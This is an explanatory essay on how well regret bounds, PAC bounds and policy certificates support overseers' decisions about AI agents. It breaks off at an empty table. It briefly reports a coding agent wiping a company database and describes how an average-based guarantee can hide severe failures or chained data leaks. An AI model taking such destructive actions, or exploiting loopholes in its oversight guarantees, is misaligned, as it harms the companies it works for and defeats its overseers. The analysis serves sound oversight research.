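# Prospective and retrospective guarantees: which ones help an overseer decide what an AI system may do next

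## What does an overseer need to know before saying yes?

A guarantee about an AI system is a stated limit on how often, or how badly, the system will fail. A *prospective guarantee* is given before an act and applies to that act. A *retrospective guarantee* applies to a total or an average over many acts and does not identify the ones that go wrong. Researchers and companies offer both as evidence of safety, and the two are easy to confuse because both are usually expressed as a small percentage.

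The overseer is the person, team or authority that has to act on that percentage and can allow, limit or refuse what an AI system does next. A go/no-go decision is the choice to allow or refuse a defined next step. Overseers of AI agents face many of these decisions because agents, which are language models with tools, run code, change databases and send messages themselves. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but it may be impossible to undo an agent's mistake, such as deleting a database table.

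### Five sizes of decision

The smallest go/no-go decision is whether to allow one action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default requires the user to approve each action manually, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The next larger decision is whether to allow an episode, one complete run of a task. A user who turns on full auto-approval approves a whole session at once. New users do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they have not simply stopped monitoring it.

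A wider rollout puts the same system in more places or in front of more people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reviews each candidate version of its driving system before approving it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists "the sought scale of deployment" among the factors in this review, so approval for a small fleet does not extend to a large one.

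The two largest decisions are whether to release a model and whether to train another. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a general rule that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The stated reason for the delay, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", does not include a failure probability, and it is hard to see how anyone would compute one at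 this scale.

The larger the decision an overseer makes, the smaller the share of the resulting actions anyone will see. Approving a release means approving a very large number of actions that nobody will inspect one by one. Human involvement can also fall within single tasks. Anthropic found some form of it in 87% of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

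### When to allow

Suppose an act brings a gain G if it goes right and a loss L if it goes wrong, and refusing it brings nothing either way. If p is the probability that the act goes wrong, then allowing it is worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is above zero when p(G + L) is smaller than G. So the overseer should allow the act when

p < G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 99, the limit is 1/100, or 1%. The limit depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is 50% if the loss from a mistake equals the gain from a success, and 0.01% if the loss is 9,999 times the gain.

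The break-even rule is crude in a few ways. Refusing often causes a loss too. If that loss is C, the limit rises to (G + C)/(G + L), so a C of 1 would double the limit from 1% to 2%. The rule also treats a loss of 99 as exactly cancelled by ninety-nine gains of 1, and an organisation that could not survive the loss will want a stricter rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a different aim, which is to get as much useful output as possible while keeping the expected loss from violations within acceptable bounds. Those bounds apply to the total across everything an organisation's agents do, so if they are tight, an overseer will refuse some acts that pass the break-even rule.

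The overseer also needs to know what counts as one act, because the risk of failure accumulates across actions. Twenty independent actions that each fail 1% of the time produce at least one failure about 18% of the time. If a single failure spoils an episode of twenty actions, and the episode's failure rate must stay within 1%, each action can fail at most about 0.05% of the time.

The hardest part is p, which has to be the probability for this act in this situation. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent's step can be harmless or harmful depending on the steps before it. Reading a customer database and emailing an outside address are both ordinary work, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the data. They propose a function that takes in the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability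 of violation that the rule needs. However, their paper is conceptual, contains no experiments, and mostly assumes that someone can build such functions. Asking a human does not solve this problem. A reviewer can judge whether a proposed action looks acceptable, but the path leading up to it may already contain a violation, and a reviewer with too much context to read and little time may approve the action without checking it properly.

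### A thousand database changes

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's database. The company can reverse 980 of them by restoring the old values, but it can't reverse the other 20. Five changes fail. With G = 1 and L = 99 for every change, the limit is 1%. The average failure rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, so the agent passes.

Suppose all five failures fall among the 20 irreversible changes. The failure rate there is 25%, twenty-five times the limit, and the rate among the other 980 is zero. Under the rule, the 1,000 changes were worth 995 − 5 × 99 = 500 in total, but the 20 irreversible ones were worth 15 − 5 × 99 = −480. An overseer who held back those 20 and allowed the rest would have ended up with 980.

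If the overseer must approve all the changes or none, the 0.5% average is the right figure to use, and the answer should be "yes". But most of the value of having an overseer comes from deciding on each change separately, and the average is the wrong figure for that.

Failures tend to have causes, so all five could plausibly land among the 20, even though that would happen only about twice in a billion tries if failures struck changes at random. An agent that misunderstands how deletion works will fail on deletions, which are the changes a company is least able to undo. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

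The example's 2% share of irreversible changes is invented but plausible. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible. That figure is rough, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also warns that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier."

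A person who has to review all 1,000 changes may miss the one consequential call among hundreds, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research. A better plan is to require approval only for the changes that matter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how to do this without pausing the whole task. Software traces which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval, suspends those, and lets the others run.

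The example also bears on when to give agents more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance, and advises organisations that deploy agents to match oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. Following both pieces of advice requires separate performance records for reversible and irreversible actions. The database agent's overall failure rate of 0.5% would have justified relaxing approval for all its actions, but separate records would have shown that the 20 irreversible actions still needed approval and only the 980 reversible ones did not.

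### The parts of a guarantee

Here is a made-up but typical guarantee for the database agent: *if new changes come from the same mix as the ones already tested, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of them will fail.* It has five parts, and an overseer can make a mistake about any of them.

One thing the overseer needs to know is what the guarantee covers. This one covers failures, as the decision rule requires, but many cover something else, such as how close a system comes to the best achievable performance. If even the best achievable agent would delete the wrong table one time in ten, knowing that a system is close to the best doesn't help an overseer who needs to keep failures within a 1% limit.

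The timing of a guarantee also matters. If the overseer receives the figure after the agent has made the change, the overseer can use it only to decide about later changes.

The overseer also needs to know the confidence level, here 95%, which people often leave out when they quote the bound. The remaining 5% is the chance that the testers drew an unlucky sample and the 1% bound is false. An overseer who allows a change whenever the bound is at or below 1% has to add the two, so the chance of allowing a change that then fails could be as high as 1% + 5% = 6%. Keeping the total at or below 1% would take, for instance, a 0.5% bound at 99.5% confidence.

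In the database example, the probability of failure depends on which group of changes it is calculated over. A change drawn at random from all 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of failure, but one drawn from the 20 irreversible changes has a 25% chance, because all five failures are in that group. An overseer looking at a proposed deletion knows which group it belongs to, so the 0.5% no longer applies.

Finally, the overseer needs to know what the guarantee assumes. Here, it assumes that new changes will come from the same mix as the tested ones. If next month's work is mostly deletions, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the agent hasn't changed.

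Published guarantees can be broken down in the same way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys "probably approximately correct" guarantees. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, and produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The typical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy earns within ε of the best possible expected reward after a given number of episodes. It covers expected reward, not what happens in a particular run. A mathematician can state it before training starts. Its level is 1 − δ, taken over the chance events of training. The sharpest versions assume an environment with few enough states and actions to list in a table, and a real company database has far too many.

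### Before or after, one case or many

The words "prospective" and "retrospective" tend to conflate two distinctions: whether a statement comes before or after the act, and whether it concerns a single case or an average. All four combinations exist, and each can be illustrated with the database agent.

| | About one case | About a total or an average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act | The next change will fail with probability at most 1%. | At most 10 of the next 1,000 changes will fail. |
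| After the act | Change 412 deleted the wrong table. | Five of the 1,000 changes failed. |

An overseer would most like to have a bound on the single case at hand, given in advance. *Policy Certificates* (2018) introduced such a bound for each episode of a learning system, which lets users step in if the guaranteed performance is too low. But an overseer who insists on a guarantee in advance will turn down some actions that would have gone well. *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (2026) studies a program that rounds a computed policy into a simpler one for deployment, and compares bounds available before the rounding with an exact check of the finished policy. The finished policy beat the baseline in all 139 test cases, and the exact check confirmed this every time. The better of the two advance bounds confirmed 103. It was too loose to confirm the other 36,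 all of which were cases where rewards further in the future carried more weight.

Findings about single cases, such as incident reports, are useful, but they are not guarantees, and they come too late to help an overseer decide whether to allow the act they describe. When an agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls this notification rather than control.

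Models that are good at explaining failures afterwards do not seem to be reliably good at preventing them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested both skills on runs by AI agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. In the after-the-fact test, a model read a run that it knew had failed and proposed one replacement action. The researchers then restored the shop to that moment, swapped in the new action and let the agent carry on. In the live test, a model saw each irreversible action before it happened and had to allow or replace it without knowing how the run would end. Five models took the live test, on 62 failing runs and 25 successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures but the worst at live supervision, and on the same runs it scored 14.5 points lower in the live test than in the after-the-fact test. The evidence is limited to five supervisors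 and one simulated shop. The live test is also harder by construction, because the supervisor has less information and fewer places to act, but an overseer works under the same constraints.

Specialists already use "prospective" and "retrospective", but in slightly different senses. Steier says policy certificates make a retrospective guarantee prospective, because they give the overseer a bound on the policy currently in use instead of a promise that training will have produced a good policy by the end. Favarò and colleagues use the words only for timing, and treat single events versus aggregates as a separate matter. In their usage, prospective analysis qualifies a driving system before deployment, and retrospective measures from the road later confirm it.

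As defined at the start, a prospective guarantee must come in advance and apply to a single case. Any bound on a total or average is retrospective, even if it comes in advance, because it limits only what the overseer will find when adding everything up at the end. The standard example is a bound on regret, which is the sum, over all episodes so far, of how far each policy's expected reward fell short of the best possible. Even if a regret bound is proved before the first episode, the overseer can't tell from it which episodes will go badly.

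## What does a regret bound say about the next episode?

A system that learns by trial and error makes mistakes along the way, and most of the theory about such systems limits what the mistakes cost in total. Let V* be the reward that the best possible policy earns in an episode on average, and V(k) the average reward of the policy that the system uses in episode k. The optimality gap in episode k is Δ(k) = V* − V(k), and the regret after T episodes is

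R(T) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T).

A regret bound is a proof that R(T) stays below some function of T, either on average over the randomness in learning or with high probability. In most episodic problems, the best achievable bound grows like √T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average gap R(T)/T shrinks towards zero. Theorists call such regret *sublinear*.

Suppose every gap lies between 0 and 1, and a mathematician has proved that R(T) ≤ 2√T for every T. The system then runs 10,000 episodes with no gap at all. Its regret is 0, and the bound stands at 2√10,000 = 200. If the next n episodes all fail completely, with a gap of 1 each, the regret rises to n, and the bound still holds as long as

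n ≤ 2√(10,000 + n).

Squaring both sides gives n² − 4n − 40,000 ≤ 0, so n can be at most 2 + √40,004, or about 202.01. The next 202 episodes can therefore all fail without contradicting the bound. A 203rd failure in a row would break it, since 2√10,203 is about 202.02. After the 202 failures, the system would need 100 perfect episodes before it could fail completely again without breaking the bound.

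The longer a system's clean record, the more failures in a row the bound allows. After a million perfect episodes it allows 2,002, because the allowance keeps growing and the system has used none of it. A clean record may be good evidence for other reasons, but a regret bound doesn't make it a guarantee about the next episode.

Isolated late failures are normal for these algorithms, though a run of 202 failures after 10,000 successes would be strange. Many of them rate each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus shrinks each time the algorithm tries the action and otherwise grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Eventually the bonus on a bad action is large enough that the algorithm tries it again. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that an algorithm choosing drug treatments could have the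 best possible regret bound and still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment. Regret also counts one severe complication with a gap of 1 the same as a hundred minor side effects with a gap of 0.01 each.

### Counting mistakes instead of adding them up

The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee in the previous section was about the policy that a system has at the end of its training. Another version counts mistakes along the way. Choose a tolerance ε, and let N(ε) be the number of episodes, over the system's whole future, in which the gap is larger than ε. A mistake-count PAC bound has the form

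P( N(ε) > F ) ≤ δ,

where F grows at most polynomially in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem.

Suppose F is 100 for a tolerance of 0.1. After 10,000 perfect episodes, the next 100 can still fail completely. Any episode outside those 100 can also have a gap of 0.1, however long the algorithm runs, because the bound ignores gaps within the tolerance. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms do keep such a gap, because they stop learning once their policy is good enough.

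They propose *uniform-PAC*, which bounds this count for every tolerance at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) ≤ F(ε) for all ε. If F(ε) = 1/ε², then at most 100 episodes have a gap above 0.1, at most 4 have a gap above 0.5, and at most one fails completely. The policies also converge to the best possible one, which neither a regret bound nor an ordinary PAC bound ensures.

A uniform-PAC bound implies a regret bound. An episode with a gap of 0.3 counts as a mistake at every tolerance below 0.3, so adding up the mistake counts over all tolerances gives back the sum of the gaps. Steier gives the general formula. With F(ε) = 1/ε² it becomes

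R(T) ≤ ∫₀¹ min(T, 1/ε²) dε = 2√T − 1,

which is almost exactly the regret bound in the example. An overseer who has only the regret bound must allow for 202 complete failures in a row, though, while one who has the uniform-PAC bound must allow for a single one.

| Guarantee | What it still allows after 10,000 perfect episodes |
|---|---|
| Regret of at most 2√T | 202 complete failures in a row, and more later |
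| At most 100 episodes with a gap above 0.1 | 100 complete failures in a row, and a gap of 0.1 in every other episode |
| At most 1/ε² episodes with a gap above ε, for every ε | One complete failure, at any time |

Even the uniform-PAC bound leaves open whether that one failure comes in the next episode or the millionth. The constant of 1 in 1/ε² is also far too optimistic. Dann and colleagues built an algorithm called UBEV to meet the uniform-PAC standard. Before constants and logarithmic factors, their formula for a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode allows on the order of a billion episodes that lose more than a tenth of the maximum reward, which is more than any realistic deployment would use up.

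Better mathematics cannot rule out late mistakes altogether. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite number of mistakes at small tolerances. Suppose treatment A looks slightly better than treatment B. An algorithm that stops trying B for good may have been misled by its data, in which case it loses a little in every later episode. To keep its expected regret sublinear, an algorithm must keep trying B. Uniform-PAC algorithms are consistent with this result only because their guarantee may fail with probability δ.

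### When an average is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose proposals rely on guarantees of this kind, faced the 202-failures objection in an online discussion of his research plans. A critic imagined a model whose total regret was 1,000 below its proven bound. The model could get its next 1,000 questions wrong, so asking it the same thing many times would prove nothing. Christiano agreed that a thousand bad results in a row were possible, but he wanted a guarantee that, on any sequence of questions, the model does almost as well on average as the best model in some comparison class. He said that anyone who needed a good answer could ask 1,001 times, still a tiny fraction of all the training.

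That works only for someone who can recognise the good answer among a thousand bad ones. The critic worried instead that the system could incur its remaining allowed regret after deployment, when it might act far too fast for people to correct it. Christiano conceded this and said it was true of any machine learning system.

He explains why he wants an average in the essay *Online guarantees and AI control*. He argues that a guarantee for new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training data is nearly impossible to use rigorously, because real cases that arrive after training normally come from a different one. An *online* guarantee, with a regret bound as the standard example, covers any sequence of cases, so it doesn't require the distribution to stay the same. It is also almost as easy to obtain as the first kind of guarantee.

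The essay also gives a good argument against relying on a regret bound. Suppose a predictor matches human performance overall but can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Its gains on that detail can offset completely wrong predictions on important questions. If it gains 0.01 on each of 10,000 trivial predictions, it can fail 100 important ones and still match the human total. Christiano suggests comparing the predictor with a person who can consult it and overrule it on important questions, since that person would do much better, but he calls this repair unsatisfying.

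His later post *low stakes alignment* sets out when an average should be good enough. A situation is low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total value, and k the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a mistake. The goal is to finish within about

ρk√T

of what an aligned system, one that does what people want, would have achieved over T decisions. The argument replaces the aligned system's decisions with the real system's, one at a time. The cost of each replacement includes its later consequences, and the costs add up to the whole shortfall. So the shortfall is an ordinary regret, and retraining on new data keeps it small even when the kind of work changes.

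The argument works only if the possible loss from each decision is small. In the previous section's example, a success gained 1 and a failure lost 99, so 10,000 successes followed by 202 failures give a net loss of 9,998 (10,000 − 19,998). If each failure lost only 1, the same record would give a net gain of 9,798. Giving important decisions more weight in training doesn't solve this problem, because a decision that counts 10,000 times as much also makes ρ 10,000 times as large.

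Correction also has to be faster than damage. With ρ = 1 and T = 10,000, ρk√T is 100 if the system learns from each mistake before its next decision (k = 1), or 1% of the 10,000 at stake. If 100 decisions pass first (k = 100), it is 10,000, the full amount at stake. The coding agent that wiped a company's database in April 2026 took nine seconds, which is too little time to retrain a model.

Accurate feedback is the hardest condition to meet. The proof assumes that someone can measure how good each decision was, and Christiano admits that this may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. He also describes a world in which safeguards make every big change slow, but things still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. Each loss is small and there is plenty of time for correction, but nobody knows that anything needs correcting. The √T bound also holds for the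 standard training method only when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), which it isn't for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold on heuristic grounds.

For the database agent, these conditions plausibly hold for the 980 changes that the company can reverse, provided someone notices the errors soon, but they fail for the 20 that it can't. Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate problem.

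### Traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *trap* as a state that makes regret grow in proportion to time once the system enters it. In her example, action a earns a reward of 1 every time, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, a and b swap roles. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has no evidence about which action is safe when it makes its first move. If it picks b with probability q, its expected loss over T steps is about qT in the first world and about (1 − q)T in the second. These add up to about T, so the loss is about T/2 or more in at least one of the worlds, and no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both.

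Some ordinary regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps. Others assume that it resets at the start of each episode, or compare the system in each episode with the best that anyone could still do after its earlier mistakes. Under that last definition, a system that has deleted a customer table incurs no further regret for the loss, because the best possible policy can't use the missing table either. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such bounds for general enough environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying things at random.

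So an overseer should ask whether each of the system's episodes starts afresh, as a game of chess does. Changes to a company's database carry over into the next episode unless somebody restores it each time.

Kosoy recovers a regret bound by adding one more option: the agent can hand a decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place while the agent watches. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small chance of choosing the best action. It doesn't have to be good at the task otherwise. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and then proceeds as follows:

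1. At the start of each stretch of time, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor avoids traps.
3. If the check fails, it hands the decision to the advisor.
4. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

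The regret bound then grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead the agent cares about), and the bound on handovers grows as the 1/4 power. For a horizon of 100 million steps, these powers give a regret of about a million and about 100 handovers. But both bounds are also multiplied by the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, among other factors. With ten hypotheses, that factor is about 32, which raises the regret bound to about a third of the total available reward. The agent may also drop the true hypothesis, after which its safety check is unreliable.

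### Asking for help

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal if a single failure is irreversible. Suppose each of 10,000 rounds carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chances add up to 100, which is within a regret bound of 2√T = 200, where T is the number of rounds, but the probability of surviving every round is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore set a stricter target in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and require the difference between the agent's product and a human mentor's to go to zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help less and less often.

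The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help rarely enough to become self-sufficient is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where advice about one doesn't help in another. The agent meets most sections without having asked about them, so it has to guess.

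Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The second is that advice carries over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x raises the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take, and this keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

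*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward, in worlds with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. Kosoy's theorem covers only finitely many states, but Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, whereas the newer result guarantees only that the agent comes close to its mentor.

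The algorithm has to ask a great many questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow like T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of steps. With n = 10 and a million steps, the algorithm asks about 530,000 questions, or more than one for every two steps, ignoring constant factors. It also has to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody knows how to do. Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing data could cut the number of questions.

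A mentor may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can either carry out a task or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting can lose any amount. They prove sublinear regret if the rewards vary smoothly between similar situations and the situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution. The result also depends on the agent being able to do nothing without causing harm, which is usually possible for a database agent but not for a car on a motorway.

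All of these algorithms make a go/no-go decision before each act, which is what an overseer wants. The main theorems limit a total across acts, but the distance rule that Plaut and colleagues use also limits the added risk of each act. When their agent acts without asking, its chance of causing a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's in the same situation by at most the distance threshold times the constant in their assumption about similar situations. The algorithm can run without knowing that constant, but an overseer would need it to calculate the limit for the next act.

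### Freezing a policy

There is a way to get from a regret bound to a statement about the next episode, as long as the system stops learning. Theorists call it *online-to-batch conversion*. Save the policy from each of the T episodes, pick one of them at random with equal probability, and use it from then on without changing it. Its expected gap is the average of all the gaps, so

E[gap] = E[R(T)]/T ≤ 2√10,000/10,000 = 0.02.

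Because the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality turns this average into a limit on the probability of a large gap. If the chance of a gap above 0.2 were more than 10%, those cases alone would push the average above 0.02. So the chance is at most 0.02/0.2 = 10%. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) uses the same step to show that, with probability at least 2/3, the gap is at most three times the average, which is 0.06 here.

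Higher confidence requires many more episodes. According to *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the average regret must be at most εδ for the probability of a gap above ε to be at most δ. With ε = 0.2, cutting that probability from 10% to 1% requires an average regret of 0.002. Since the average falls like 2/√T over T episodes, that takes a million episodes instead of 10,000.

The conversion avoids the 202 failures because it never uses the policies that would have produced them. If the first 10,000 episodes were perfect, every saved policy is perfect, and what the learner would have done next doesn't matter. If the system instead failed completely in 200 early episodes, a saved policy picked at random has a 2% chance of being one that failed. Using the most recent policy is riskier if the bound is all we know, because the learner may have just begun a bad stretch.

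The calculation applies only while the policy stays fixed. If the system resumes learning, the overseer needs a new bound for each episode, such as a policy certificate. The draw must also be random, so an operator who redraws until a favourite comes up can't quote the same 2%. The environment must respond to actions as it did during the run, and the rewards must mean the same thing.

New episodes must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the old ones. *Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (2015) explains that low regret means the saved rules did well on average on past cases, which carries over to a new case only if it comes from the same source. Requiring this gives up the main attraction of the online guarantee, which was that it held for any sequence of cases. The starting point can still vary between episodes, as long as its distribution stays the same. *Statistical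 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by adding an opening step with only one possible action, so that the random start becomes part of the environment.

Suppose an episode earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the best policy never fails. The frozen policy then fails in the next episode with probability at most 2%. This bound is above the 1% limit for an act whose failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, and the system would have needed 40,000 episodes of learning to get even the 2% bound. The 2% is also an average over all the tasks the agent might get. If 2% of those tasks are irreversible, a policy that fails all of them and succeeds at everything else has a gap of exactly 0.02, which the bound allows.

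## Can a learning system state how well its next episode will go?

An overseer approving each episode of a system that is still learning can use policy certificates, which Dann, Li, Wei and Brunskill proposed in *Policy Certificates*. Before every episode, their algorithms output the policy they are about to run and two certificates. The *return certificate* is an interval for the policy's expected return, which is its total reward in the episode averaged over chance events. The *optimality certificate* is an upper limit on how far that expected return falls below the best possible policy's. Nobody can observe the expected return or this shortfall directly, even afterwards, because an episode yields a single total reward, which may be lucky or unlucky, and gives no information about what the best possible policy would have earned.

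Certificates can also depend on the *context*, the information available before the episode starts. If each episode is the treatment of one patient, the context is that patient's background. An algorithm that has treated thousands of ordinary patients but only three unusual ones can issue a narrow certificate for the next ordinary patient and a wide certificate for the next unusual patient.

### The two conditions

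Let I(k) be the return certificate for episode k, ε(k) the optimality certificate and Δ(k) the true gap. An algorithm has an *individual policy certificate* (IPOC) bound if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it meets two conditions:

1. In every episode k, the policy's expected return lies in I(k), and Δ(k) ≤ ε(k).
2. Large certificates are limited. Either the sum ε(1) + … + ε(T) stays below a bound F(T) for every T, or the number of episodes with ε(k) > ε stays below a bound F(ε) for every tolerance ε.

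The definition also requires ε(k) to be at least the width of I(k), so a small optimality certificate comes with a narrow return interval.

The first condition alone is trivial to meet. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm can output the same always true but uninformative bounds before every episode: the return will be between 0 and 1, and the gap will be at most 1. The second condition rules this out if F(T) grows more slowly than T, because certificates of 1 in every episode add up to T.

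The failure probability δ covers all episodes at once. With δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every certificate the algorithm ever issues is correct. An overseer can therefore search through 10,000 certificates and pick the smallest without raising the risk of error. If the 95% applied to each certificate separately, about 500 of the 10,000 could be wrong, and an unusually small one would likely be among them.

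### How ORLC computes a certificate

ORLC, short for "optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates", works in environments with a finite number of states S and actions A, and episodes of H steps. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and averages the rewards and the resulting next states. These averages form an empirical model of the environment.
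2. It gives each state and action an error margin ψ, which shrinks as the count grows.
3. It starts at the last step and works backwards, computing two values for each action. The optimistic value is the average reward, plus the optimistic value of the next state averaged over the model, plus ψ. The pessimistic value is the average reward, plus the pessimistic value of the next state, minus ψ.
4. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest optimistic value. These choices are the policy for the episode.
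5. It outputs the interval from the pessimistic to the optimistic value of the starting state as the return certificate, and the width of that interval as the optimality certificate.

It then runs the episode and adds the results to its data.

In a two-step episode where every margin is 0.1, if the average reward at the last step is 0.7, that step's value lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the average reward at the first step is 0.5, its optimistic value is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.4 and its pessimistic value is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.0. The return certificate is the interval from 1.0 to 1.4, and the gap is at most 0.4. Each step adds twice its margin to the interval's width, so long episodes need very small margins to keep the interval narrow.

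The width limits the gap because of a simple chain of inequalities:

pessimistic value ≤ return of this policy ≤ best possible return ≤ optimistic value.

The pessimistic bound is harder to prove. Standard confidence intervals assume that the policy was fixed before the data was collected, but ORLC computes its policy from the data, so it tends to favour actions that happened to go well. ORLC therefore first estimates the value of the best possible policy, which doesn't depend on the data. It then subtracts a limit on how far the current policy falls short, which it already has from the later steps. The pessimistic values also speed up learning, because they limit how far the optimistic values can overshoot and so allow smaller margins.

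Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes in which ORLC issues a certificate above ε is at most

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε.

With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the maximum return), the formula gives about 100 million episodes. This is the worst case, and real problems may be much easier. But for tolerances below about 1/(SH), no algorithm can improve on the formula by more than logarithmic factors.

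### From certificates to regret, but not back

Every gap is at most its certificate, so a limit on the certificates is also a limit on regret:

R(T) = Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ ε(1) + … + ε(T) ≤ F(T).

The version that counts large certificates implies a uniform-PAC bound in the same way, because any episode with a gap above ε also has a certificate above ε.

Conversely, a bound on total regret doesn't give a useful bound on the gap in a single episode. If we know only that R(T) ≤ 2√T, the most we can deduce about episode k is that Δ(k) ≤ 2√k. This bound is always at least 2, and we already knew that the gap was at most 1.

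Certificates also help the overseer choose which policy to freeze. In the previous section, the overseer had to draw a saved policy at random because nothing distinguished the good ones from the bad. Suppose the certificates over 10,000 episodes add up to at most 2√10,000 = 200. The smallest is then at most 0.02, and the overseer can freeze the policy that came with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy has a gap of at most 0.02, whereas a randomly drawn policy could have a gap above 0.2 with a probability of up to 10%. This works only if all episodes share the same context, because a policy with a good certificate for one patient may do badly for the next.

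### A shift in the cases

The main simulation in *Policy Certificates* used ORLC-SI, a variant for problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on the context. The environment had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, and the context was a list of 10 numbers. The algorithm ran for 4 million episodes. Some kinds of context were rare for the first 2 million and then became common. The hidden gaps jumped after this change because the algorithm had little experience of these contexts. The certificates jumped too, and their correlation with the gaps was 0.94.

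This is a good result in a favourable setting. The simulated environment satisfied the linear assumption exactly, and only the mix of contexts changed. The guarantee held throughout because the proof allows contexts in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. If the rewards for a given context had changed instead, the old data would have been misleading, and the algorithm would not have widened the certificates to account for it.

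A high correlation also doesn't mean that the certificates are close to the true gaps. In a second simulation, with one-step episodes, the correlation was 0.88, but when the certificate was above 0.2, the true gap was above 0.2 in just over 42% of cases. More than half of the alarms at that level were therefore false.

A third simulation suggests that the certificates reflect drops in performance that a simpler monitor, which only checks whether a case looks familiar, would miss. The simulation had 100 actions and no context, so every episode looked the same. Performance still dropped now and then, when the algorithm went back to test an inferior action, and the certificates rose at those moments.

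### Using a certificate as a gate

Steier recommends using certificates as a deployment gate, which means running the policy if the certificate is within the tolerance and collecting more data otherwise. A human can also take over the episode. Such a gate might treat three tasks for the database agent as follows. A success earns 1 and a failure 0, so the expected return is the probability of success.

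| Task | Return certificate | Optimality certificate | Gate: gap at most 0.05 | Gate: success at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
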